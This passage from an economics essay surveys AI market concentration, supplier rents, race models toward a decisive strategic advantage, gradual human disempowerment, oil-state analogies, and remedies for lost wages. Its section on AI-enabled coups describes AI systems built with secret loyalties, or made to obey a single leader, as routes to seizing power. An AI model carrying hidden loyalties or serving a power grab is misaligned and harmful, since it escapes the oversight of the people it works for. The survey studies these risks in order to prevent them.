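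A more serious problem with their argument is that companies choose how much to spend on training. The economist John Sutton showed in 1991 that when firms can improve a product by spending more up front, a larger market can lead them to raise that spending instead of making room for more firms. In Goldstein and Salib's example, training takes about 8% of OpenAI's revenue. In their 2045 scenario, companies earn only 1% above the cost of running their models. They could not keep spending 8% on training at that margin, and some would have to leave the market until those remaining could charge more.

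A slightly worse model may also be worth far less. Consider a job with 50 steps, where one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job correctly 61% of the time, compared with 8% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time. Goldstein and Salib accept that a leader can charge monopoly prices for whatever open models can't yet do. That could include replacing whole employees, which is where most of the money would be.

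Customers may be slow to switch AI providers, because businesses build their software around one provider's model and store their data with it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that this can make a business dependent on one provider even when several exist. It also models a provider that competes with its own customers.

### Leads, prices and market shares

The lead in AI changes hands, but only among a few companies. Goldstein and Salib count four that could plausibly claim the world's best model at some point over two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The top position was still changing in 2026. On September 7, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and by the end of the month Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led alone. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's models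 had the highest score in March 2023, December 2024, August 2025 and September 2026, though other companies may have led in between.

The cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has dropped about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper that quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated a five- to tenfold decline per year.

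Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag by about six months. At Epoch's rate of price decline, a customer who waits six months for the same performance pays 72% less, and one who waits four months pays 57% less. This limits what a developer can earn from any one model, but a company that always had the newest model could keep charging a premium.

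*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, measures concentration with an index. The standard version sums the squares of competitors' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal competitors that would produce that score.

| Market | Index | Equal competitors |
|---|---|---|
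| Frontier models by developer, 2025 | 490 | 20 |
| Cloud computing by company | 1,410 | 7 |
| Frontier models by country, 2023 | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Frontier models by country, 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |

The first row makes the industry look more competitive than it is for customers, because it counts the models each developer has produced rather than sales. Competition between countries looks much weaker. In 2025, Chinese organizations released 48% of the frontier models in the sample and American ones 41%. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between models. Its users are probably more sensitive to price than the average ChatGPT subscriber.

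OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion by March 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that it was near $70 billion, and a Reuters source put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. If these figures are right, the two companies had similar revenue, which looks more like a duopoly than a monopoly, and their combined annualized revenue equaled roughly 0.12% of world output. But revenue is not the same as rent, and Goldstein and Salib note that frontier developers have been operating at a significant loss, probably because they invest so much in research and growth.

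AI's effect on market concentration could be different among the companies that use it than among those that build it. Firooz (2026) modeled firms that adopt AI and predicted that industries would probably become less concentrated as adoption spreads beyond its current level, because smaller firms would take market share from larger ones.

### Which owners collect the rents

Competition among AI developers would not spread the gains widely if their suppliers had market power. Even if developers sold at the cost of compute, that cost would include the profits of chip makers, cloud companies and power producers.

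Chip makers earn rents because few companies can do what they do. TSMC in Taiwan has close to a monopoly on making advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has one on the machines that print their finest patterns. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. Fortune reported that its revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that American growth statistics are about 0.3 percentage points too low because they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States. These rents could shrink if AMD, Intel and Google succeed in selling competing chips.

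Three companies have 63% of the cloud market. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Much of what they earn on it will be an ordinary return on buildings and machines. They will earn rent beyond that if customers can't leave, or if demand for compute grows faster than anyone can build data centers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* ranks Google first in AI computing power because of the chips Google designs. The company also runs a large cloud business and develops models, so it could collect rents on chips, cloud services and models.

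Owners of land and energy can earn rents without any market power. If AI companies needed more sites than existed, even thousands of competing landowners would become richer, because nobody can make more land. Similarly, if new chip makers halve the cost of chips and the number of data centers then grows faster than the power supply, electricity gets more expensive and power producers collect part of the saving. Breaking up AI developers would not prevent this. New power plants would reduce the rent on energy, but the rent on land could last indefinitely.

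### When a country buys its AI from abroad

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a small country that buys AI from a foreign monopolist. In one sector, many firms sell slightly different products, and any firm that adopts AI eliminates all its unskilled jobs. The displaced workers move to another sector, such as care or teaching, where each additional worker adds less output, so wages fall. The monopolist charges firms an access fee and a price for each use, and both payments leave the country.

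The country's real income with AI, relative to its income without it, is

$$\frac{W^{AI}}{W^{0}}=\left(\frac{m^{0}}{m^{AI}}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{F}{F+\phi}\right)^{\alpha/(\sigma-1)}\frac{Y^{AI}}{Y^{0}}.$$

The first factor is the gain from lower unit costs $m$. The second is the loss of variety, because the access fee $\phi$ adds to the normal cost $F$ of running a firm and fewer firms can survive. The third is the change in income $Y$. The weight $\alpha$ is the share of spending on the sector that uses AI, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between its products.

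If $\alpha$ is one-half, $\sigma$ is 5, and AI cuts unit costs by a fifth after the usage fee, real income rises 12%. If the access fee also doubles each firm's fixed cost, the loss of variety reduces the gain to 2.5%. If wages and other domestic income then fall by 5%, the country ends up 2.6% poorer than without AI. The monopolist will usually raise its fees until firms barely prefer AI to their old workforce.

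Athey and Scott Morton call the effect on displaced workers a "double harm". The workers lose when firms replace them with cheap AI, and they can lose again if the monopolist raises the price of AI. In the paper's model, firms keep using AI at the higher price, so products become more expensive and less varied. In standard models, a higher price for a machine would help displaced workers because firms would rehire them. The second harm is less certain if the sector that takes in the displaced workers needs skilled and unskilled people in nearly fixed proportions.

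Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reached a different conclusion about monopoly. In their model, workers build the AI within the country and firms can gradually replace people with it, so the wages of replaceable workers follow the price of AI. A monopolist charges more and sells less, which slows adoption. Those workers are therefore better paid than under competition, although total output is lower.

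The disagreement depends on whether firms would go back to human workers if AI became expensive. Some probably would if they had adopted it recently, but the longer they used AI, the fewer experienced people and working routines they would have to return to. Athey and Scott Morton's result seems more relevant after long use. But it assumes a single foreign seller, while a country in 2026 could choose among several and run open-weight models itself. Athey and Scott Morton acknowledge that open-weight models may limit market power, but warn that not every provider will adapt its products to small countries. Capping only one of the monopolist's fees would not help much, because it would raise the other.

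They treat imports as an approximation for any country where AI profits don't circulate widely. A rich country that produces its own AI could have much the same problem if the profits went to a small group of shareholders who spent little on other people's work.

### The race for a decisive lead

AI risk writers came to the idea of a single winner in a different way. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the greatest ability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with probability $s$, and otherwise a disaster leaves everyone with zero. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets $1-e$, where $e$ measures how much the teams hate losing to one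 another.

With two teams that know each other's abilities, the leader chooses

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e},$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead in ability, as long as the lead is smaller than $e$. If it were any more careful, its rival would rather cut corners and win. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity ($e=1$), the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams mind losing only half as much, it drops to 40%. If the lead is only 0.1 and enmity is total, it rises to 90%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's progress.

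Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) asked whether the leading AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. The answer depended on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took days, the leading project would probably have no close competitor, but if it took decades, others would have time to catch up.

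Economists now describe markets in similar terms. In a post for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek warned of a "winner-take-all scenario" in foundation models. A natural monopolist has to sell to customers, and a government can limit its prices, whereas the race model has no customers or prices because the prize is the AI itself. A developer with a decisive lead could keep its best system private, use it for research, trading or weapons, and might be able to ignore the government. Low training costs and a large market would not prevent this.

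For customers, a six-month lag is a short wait for a much lower price. But if AI research sped up twelvefold, a developer six months ahead would make as much progress as now takes six years before its rivals reached the point where it started. The short lags of 2025 and 2026 occurred while people still did much of the research, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if AI did nearly all of it.

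The data are also less reassuring about safety than about prices, because in the race model, closely matched companies that watch one another's test scores have the strongest reasons to cut corners. The model probably exaggerates this temptation if competitors can copy the winner within months, since coming first would then be worth much less than the value of 1 the model assumes. But a developer that expected copying to become impossible soon would not have this reason to slow down.

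## How people could lose political leverage when their work is not needed

A developer that gained a decisive lead in AI could take power from everybody else. Ordinary people could also lose influence without anyone taking it, if companies and governments stopped needing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that steady improvements in AI could make this loss permanent, even if no AI system ever schemed against people. It described human extinction as a plausible result. The economic part of the argument has four premises: institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, AI removes that dependence, competition puts institutions that hold back at a disadvantage, and the economy and the state then weaken each other's protections for people.

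### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions without trying, because factories, offices, courts and armies depend on their work. Kulveit and colleagues suspected that this unintended influence matters more, and that it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of output and payments to workers are around 60%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by doing work that companies need.

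States depend on people for labor, taxes and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues pointed to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education, and democracy followed two generations later. Dictators also need people to staff the police, and police officers can refuse orders.

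Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, who argued that governments often expanded schooling after mass violence in order to teach obedience. Her account fits the premise that states depend on people's cooperation, but it suggests that the threat people posed to the state sometimes mattered more than the skills they supplied.

### What AI would change

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do the rest. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the rest, including decisions about hiring, investment and policy. This could reduce people's leverage over governments. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate and wages make up 60% of income. A general strike would cost the government at least 60% of its revenue, and probably much more, because most businesses can't run without workers. If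 wages make up only 1% of income and machines run by themselves, the same strike would cost it 1%.

A government that depends on soldiers and police officers can't do too much harm to the population it recruits them from, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and could let a state stop protests before they started. AI could also draft and interpret laws, which might become too complicated for people to contest.

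People could lose political leverage this way even if nobody wants it to happen. A company that insists on human approval for every decision could lose business to a faster rival. Employers pay taxes on wages and follow labor law when they hire a person, but they face few equivalent obligations when they use AI. People who expect machines to take over a profession stop training for it, which makes the machines more necessary. Governments also face competitive pressure from rival states. If some countries refused to automate, the countries with the most powerful economies might be those whose citizens had the least influence.

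Military technology has shifted power inside societies before. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays that makes an argument much like that of Kulveit and colleagues, uses an example from a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with it dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Whether AI weapons turn out to be more like bronze or iron depends on their cost. Large data centers favor a small elite, while cheap drones could arm almost anybody.

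The last premise is that the economy and the state can't be relied on to correct each other. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for rules that let them replace more people. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint, finds that the cost of training and running AI has concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators. A government could respond by taxing AI and sharing the proceeds, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic fix works only as long as the state still serves its people.

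### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative disempowerment in which people may stay rich or even get richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, just as wages can rise while the labor share falls. Growth statistics would look excellent while most of the economy served purposes nobody had chosen. Elections would still take place, and crime might fall, but citizens would understand and influence little of what their government did.

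Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer meet their basic needs or protect their basic freedoms. Machines might outbid them for raw materials and for land and energy, whose scarcity worried Barnett. Entertainment and other goods produced mainly by thinking might remain abundant because AI would make that work cheap. Infrastructure that only people need, such as food distribution, could decay because serving machines would earn more.

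Unless ordinary people own a large part of the machines, relative disempowerment follows almost directly from the models of full automation, in which labor's share of income approaches zero. Absolute disempowerment is much less certain because it also requires essential resources to become scarce and both governments and owners to be unwilling to provide for people. People may still live comfortably under relative disempowerment, so whether it counts as a catastrophe depends partly on how much people value control over their future for its own sake. Kulveit and colleagues thought that losing this control would be an enormous loss even if living standards held up.

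### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine named the problem after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more poverty and worse government than countries with more varied economies. A rentier state gets most of its income from such a resource instead of from taxing its citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that governments and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those in power by voting or protesting. Oil weakens the first reason, since a ruler who can sell it abroad needs roads to the port but gains little revenue from good schools.

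Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on a larger scale. Oil wells still need some workers and eventually run dry, which gives a ruler some reason to develop other industries. Advanced AI could replace even the workers, soldiers and officials that oil states employ, and it would not run out. Drago and Laine think the government would no longer gain anything from paying for schools, even though parents might still want human teachers for their children.

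Their argument began with an earlier essay by Laine, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He later added a note to it because many readers had taken "capital" to mean only money, when he also meant factories and data centers. He was more worried about humanity's position as a whole, and about whether societies could still change, than about inequality between people.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, explained the difference by the threats each ruler faced,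 with rulers who feared revolt building welfare states. Resource income therefore lets a ruler neglect his people, but how he spends it depends on whether they can threaten him.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It stayed democratic, and its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine reply that Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil, and that few states are as well prepared. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy did not. This is somewhat reassuring for established democracies. But by Drago and Laine's figures, oil supplies only about 30% of Norway's government revenue, so the state still needs its workers. Norway is therefore good evidence that institutions can manage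 a windfall, but it tells us less about what happens when a government hardly needs its citizens.

Some researchers doubt that oil causes autocracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on natural resources did not make them less democratic over the long run. Poor and badly governed countries may depend on oil because they failed to develop other industries. If so, the comparison with oil would be much weaker evidence of how AI income would affect a government.

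The analogy also assumes that owners of AI would earn easy profits, as owners of oil fields do. But the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly, and developers have to keep spending to stay ahead. Drago and Laine's argument could still hold, because a government could fund itself by taxing chip makers, power companies and ordinary machines. The argument requires profits that come from something other than human work, but they need not be monopoly profits.

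### Concessions under threat of revolt

Eibl and Hertog's explanation resembles the best-known economic theory of democratization. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson set it out in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their theory, a rich elite holds power and the rest of the population can sometimes threaten to overthrow it. Let $\theta$ be the elite's share of national income and $\mu$ the fraction of income that a revolution would destroy. Citizens now receive $1-\theta$ of income. After a successful revolution they would divide $1-\mu$ among themselves, so they gain from revolt if

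$$\theta > \mu.$$

Suppose an elite has half of national income and a revolution would destroy 30% of national income. By revolting, citizens could raise their share from 50% to 70% of the old total, a gain of 20% of national income. The elite could offer to share its wealth instead, but citizens have reason to doubt the promise, because the elite might stop paying once the crowds go home. Suppose the elite would hand over 25% of national income in any year when revolt threatened. If the threat were present every year, citizens would gain more from the promise than from revolting. If it arose in only one year in ten, the promise would be worth about 3.6% of national income a year to citizens who value next year's income at 95% of this year's. Giving citizens the vote solves the problem, because they can then set taxes themselves in quiet years too.

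The elite will instead choose repression if soldiers and police cost less than sharing power. The theory predicts that very unequal societies are unlikely to become democratic peacefully, because the rich would lose too much.

AI would change several parts of this calculation at once. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability $p$ and a failed one leaves citizens with nothing. Revolt then pays if

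$$p\,(1-\mu) > 1-\theta.$$

With the elite's share at 50% and destruction at 30%, citizens need a 71% chance of success for a revolt to be worthwhile. If the elite's share rose to 99%, a 1.4% chance would be enough. People with almost nothing to lose have much more reason to revolt, so the elite would need a much more reliable defense. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance might provide one, and would also make repression cheaper. The model does not determine whether these advantages would outweigh the stronger motive to revolt.

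Historical evidence supports the idea that fear of unrest can lead people with the vote to extend it to others. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) studied the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which English farm workers destroyed threshing machines and burned hayricks. Constituencies with more riots within 10 kilometers were more likely to elect supporters of the Great Reform Act, which extended the vote in 1832. These voters were a small, fairly wealthy minority. The rioters were losing work to machines, so the case is unusually close to job loss from AI, though one law in one country can't establish a general rule.

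Drago and Laine expect this mechanism to fail once AI can replace workers. They argue that a government could later withdraw concessions won by threatening revolt, because its underlying incentives would not have changed. Acemoglu and Robinson described the same problem of broken promises. A state with advanced AI could also detect nearly every serious threat early and use armed drones to defeat an uprising. Drago and Laine therefore think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse.

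### Inequality and democracy

Democracy could also weaken long before machines can do everything. Bell and Korinek (2023) argued in *AI's Economic Peril* that inequality and weak democracy make each other worse. In a summary of that essay, *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) wrote that high inequality brings more elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent. A weakened democracy then finds it harder to pass the policies that would reduce inequality. A large shock, such as mass displacement of workers, could speed up this cycle, leaving much wider income gaps and giving ordinary citizens a weaker voice.

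The danger of the cycle depends on how much each round adds to the next. Suppose AI moves 10% of national income to the richest people, and each percentage point they gain lets them win political changes worth another half a point. The total shift would be 20 points. If each point brought another 0.8, the total would be 50, and if each brought one or more, the model would set no limit on the shift. The strength of this feedback is hard to measure, but the same multiplier would also work in reverse, as Bell and Korinek pointed out, so a policy that strengthened democracy could reduce inequality by more than its direct effect.

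Acemoglu has given the same warning more bluntly. He told Fortune (2026) that if AI destroys jobs and creates more inequality, "U.S. democracy is not going to survive". He considered President Trump's authoritarian tendencies a danger to the country's institutions but not the root of its problems. His book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, published in August 2026, also concerns shared prosperity. *Could AI Help Remake Liberal Democracy* (2026) notes that democracies combined rising living standards with political rights for much of the late twentieth century, and that confidence in them has since declined as inequality grew.

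Surveys can measure how workers feel about this, but not how much leverage they have. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) analyzed answers from 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry tended to be more pessimistic about politics and more likely to call the system "rigged". The link was strongest among people who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status rather than mainly for its pay. Causation could run in either direction, since people who already distrust politics may also expect the worst from AI.

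Jacobs also writes that in earlier waves of automation, workers whose jobs were at risk often turned to right-wing populist parties, many of which do not favor larger welfare payments. This is a reason to doubt that voters will use the ballot to claim a share of AI income. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, poorer citizens with the vote choose redistribution, but actual voters may care more about restoring their old place in society.

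### Who needs local knowledge

Workers also have bargaining power because they know things their employers don't. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it can't be written down. A shop manager who knows which supplier is always late can order stock better than an executive in another city. The executive therefore has to leave the manager some discretion, and losing her would hurt the business.

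Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that AI could change this by recording and codifying knowledge that people once kept in their heads, so an owner can have it without the person. AI can also process far more information at headquarters. In their model, both changes make it more efficient to move decisions to the center. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predicted larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and judged the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions. They added that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power and weaken the incentive to invest in people's skills.

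The conclusion is disputed. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, Acemoglu noted that the knowledge Hayek meant cannot, by its nature, enter into statistics, and that a language model might not capture it either. But he also doubted that markets would keep information decentralized with a few giant companies developing the technology. Goldfarb's comment on the chapter, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agreed that the framework rightly draws attention to the possibility of centralization. However, another chapter in the same volume, as Agrawal and colleagues summarize it, finds that large companies lose some of their advantage when any start-up can rent excellent AI.

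Even if small companies thrived, their employees could lose leverage. A ten-person company that rents AI relies on the knowledge of very few workers, and the AI provider might learn much of what they know. The number of firms matters for consumers, but a worker's bargaining power depends more on whether employers can do without her.

### A deliberate seizure of power

A small group could also use AI to take power on purpose. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the observation that someone who seizes a state has always needed help from many others, including soldiers, officials and engineers. Advanced AI could replace those helpers. They identify three dangers:

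- A head of state or company could fill an institution with AI systems that obey only that one person.
- A developer could give AI systems secret loyalties that survive after other people start to rely on them.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 100 officers, each of whom independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is about 0.6%. A hundred copies of one AI system would probably all obey or all refuse, so one person who controlled the system's training could decide the outcome. That uniformity could also make AI a better safeguard than human officers, if developers trained it to refuse unlawful orders and outsiders could check the training. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for hidden loyalties in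 AI systems, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions.

Under Shah and colleagues' test, a coup is not a structural harm, because stopping one conspirator could prevent it. Coups and the loss of political leverage still reinforce each other. Citizens whose work, taxes and military service no longer matter have fewer ways to resist a coup, and a government that took power in a coup would be free to remove whatever rights remained. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects security concerns to draw the leading AI companies into the state. He thinks the question of who controls the people who control AI is more pressing than whether AI escapes human control.

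### Rights without leverage

Many people have rights without much economic leverage. Pensioners can't strike, yet rich democracies commonly spend more on pensions than on schools. Children produce almost nothing, but the law protects them. One reply is that these groups have allies in workers, whose work governments need. Workers expect to grow old and have parents to support, children will become workers, and a government that abandoned either group would anger people it needs. If governments needed nobody's work, pensioners and children would have no such allies.

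The reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. Pensioners also have votes, and laws and family feeling have sustained large payments to them for generations. This suggests that institutions can go on serving people whom the economy doesn't need, at least while the people who run those institutions come from the same families and culture. In Carvalho's worst case, that condition fails too, because elites who no longer depend on anyone else cut their ties with the rest of society and retreat into isolated households with their own machines.

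An unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could survive while losing their effect, because politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems to propose, write and interpret laws. On Acemoglu and Robinson's account, legal rights also need actual power behind them. Leaders have reason to obey election results because ignoring them would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers refusing orders. Machines could remove most of these risks.

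Losing leverage makes democratic rights easier to remove, but removing them would still take a coup or a long run of bad elections. Someone would have to break the rules or persuade voters to give up their power, and courts, opposition parties and rival leaders would have reasons to resist. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives more detail on what a state would look like after its citizens had lost power than on how a well-established democracy would get there.

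Elites may also disagree about whether to protect people's incomes. Companies that sell to the public need customers with money, and because consumer spending is about 70% of American output, that includes most companies. But each company still gains by cutting its own wage bill, since its workers are a tiny fraction of its customers. Drago and Laine expect consumer businesses to shrink as their customers lose income, while landowners and energy companies grow richer by supplying other powerful organizations. If they are right, the elites with the most reason to protect people's incomes would lose power first.

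Political factions might still seek public support against their rivals, as some did when they extended the vote. That support helps a faction only while it brings votes that count, useful work or people willing to fight. A split among elites would therefore protect people best if it happened before one side could win without public support.

### Opposition and its timing

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is the most detailed criticism of gradual scenarios so far. He argues that they leave out social mechanisms, especially collective action and conflict, so in them society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has a similar theory about accumulating risks, include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process.

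Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe is happening as well as to what is. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, people who expect AI to make them irrelevant might organize against it, vote for restrictions or form attachments to it long before it has the predicted effects. He also argues that countries with different political systems would adopt AI at different speeds, and that some trends could reverse. He calls a sudden social break caused by people's expectations of advanced AI a "social singularity", and thinks some of the most serious disruptions may come from those expectations as well as from the technology.

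The criticism is fair in one respect, because Kulveit and colleagues say little about what organized opposition could achieve. They do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer mainly by explaining why pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. The Industrial Revolution is a major counterexample to a steady loss of influence. Carvalho notes that it caused widespread upheaval and fear of socialist revolution, and that advanced economies built welfare states to remove the threat.

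Those movements succeeded when factories and armies needed the people who joined them. Opposition to AI could succeed for the same reason, but only if it came while human work was still needed. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise for most of the transition and then collapse. While human work is the bottleneck, workers could win almost any concession by striking, but most would be doing well and have little reason to strike. After the collapse they would have strong reason to strike but much less power. Workers in the occupations that AI reaches first would feel the loss sooner, so opposition might start with them while other people's work was still essential. Expectations of the kind Jedlička describes could also help, because they would let people act before they had lost anything.

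Nobody has measured how much political influence people lose when their work becomes less valuable. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of output separately from capital's and labor's, the fraction of large corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Drago and Laine suggest tracking governments' sources of revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia.

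## What could make up for lost wages

If wages fell to the cost of running a machine, most people would need another source of income. They could own some of the machines, or receive money from a government that taxes the owners. Inventors could also delay the problem by building tools that make workers more valuable. Economists have worked out these remedies in some detail, but each needs somebody with the power to carry it out, and ordinary people may have the least influence once their wages have fallen.

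### Living on capital

Matthew Barnett thinks wages may well fall below subsistence, but he also expects full automation to make most people far richer. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) explain in *Life after work* that wages are only one kind of income. Most families already own something, such as a house or a retirement fund, and in a much richer world a small holding could pay for a comfortable life. The three wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, which wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

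Barnett and his co-authors compare future people to the citizens of Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month. They calculate that if AI workers raised American output tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. This is possible, because American output is about $30 trillion and payments to roughly 270 million adults would total $40 trillion, or 13% of an economy ten times as large.

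The comparison with Qatar is less reassuring than it sounds, because Qatar's rulers choose to share income that comes mostly from gas. The ruler of Equatorial Guinea, who also had plenty of resource income, shared much less of it. Barnett and colleagues expect democracies to be generous. Over the past century, rich countries raised public social spending from single-digit percentages of output to between 15% and 35%, and wealthy people, who would presumably have preferred less, could not stop them. This is good evidence that the rich can't simply buy policy, but governments needed their citizens' work throughout that period, so it is weak evidence about whether voters would keep winning once governments no longer needed it.

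Without redistribution, many people would receive little or no capital income. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) collects figures on who owns publicly traded American shares. The table applies them to an economy where output has risen tenfold and all income goes to shareholders.

| American households by wealth | Share of stocks | Income after tenfold growth, relative to today's average |
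|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 540 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 43 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 1.5 times |
| Poorer half | 1% | 0.2 times |

If the economy grew tenfold, the poorer half would live on a fifth of today's average income. Hundredfold growth would give them twice today's average, so small holdings could be enough if growth were very large. But 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Houses would not help much, because a modest family home contributes nothing to making robots. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so little of the house's value comes from scarce land.

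The gap could also keep widening. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because each extra machine was less useful without more workers to run it, which lowered returns and raised wages. If machines can run themselves, adding more of them would no longer have this effect. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20% a year, and one reinvests 90% of the income while the other reinvests half. After 30 years, the first family is eight times as rich as the second. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality.

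Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objected that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as production still needs them. Savers want a certain return after tax, so if the government taxes capital income, they invest in fewer machines and wages fall. In the economy $K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$, a 25% tax on capital income eventually cuts the capital stock by 38% and wages by 17%. Workers would end up about 4% poorer even if they received all the revenue. In the economy $K+L$, the wage doesn't depend on the amount of capital, so the same tax costs workers nothing, though it slows growth.

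Albrecht also thinks the labor share is unlikely to reach zero. That would take machines that replace people perfectly, or a return on capital that stays above what savers demand however much capital they accumulate. Fast progress makes the second less likely, because machines become obsolete sooner and investors need a higher return to cover the loss. He may well be right, but a labor share of 5% would leave most people almost as dependent on other income as a share of zero. His stronger point is that a capital tax that helps people after full automation could make them poorer if it came too early.

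### Taxing consumption, then taxing machines

Governments would lose income along with their workers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculated the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a fraction of output:

$$\frac{s_L}{1+\varepsilon s_L}.$$

Here $s_L$ is the labor share, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much people cut their hours when their pay after tax falls. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a wage tax can raise up to 46% of output when the labor share is 60%. American governments collect about 25% of output in taxes of all kinds, and a wage tax could no longer raise that much once the labor share fell below 29%. At a labor share of 1%, it could raise at most 1% of output.

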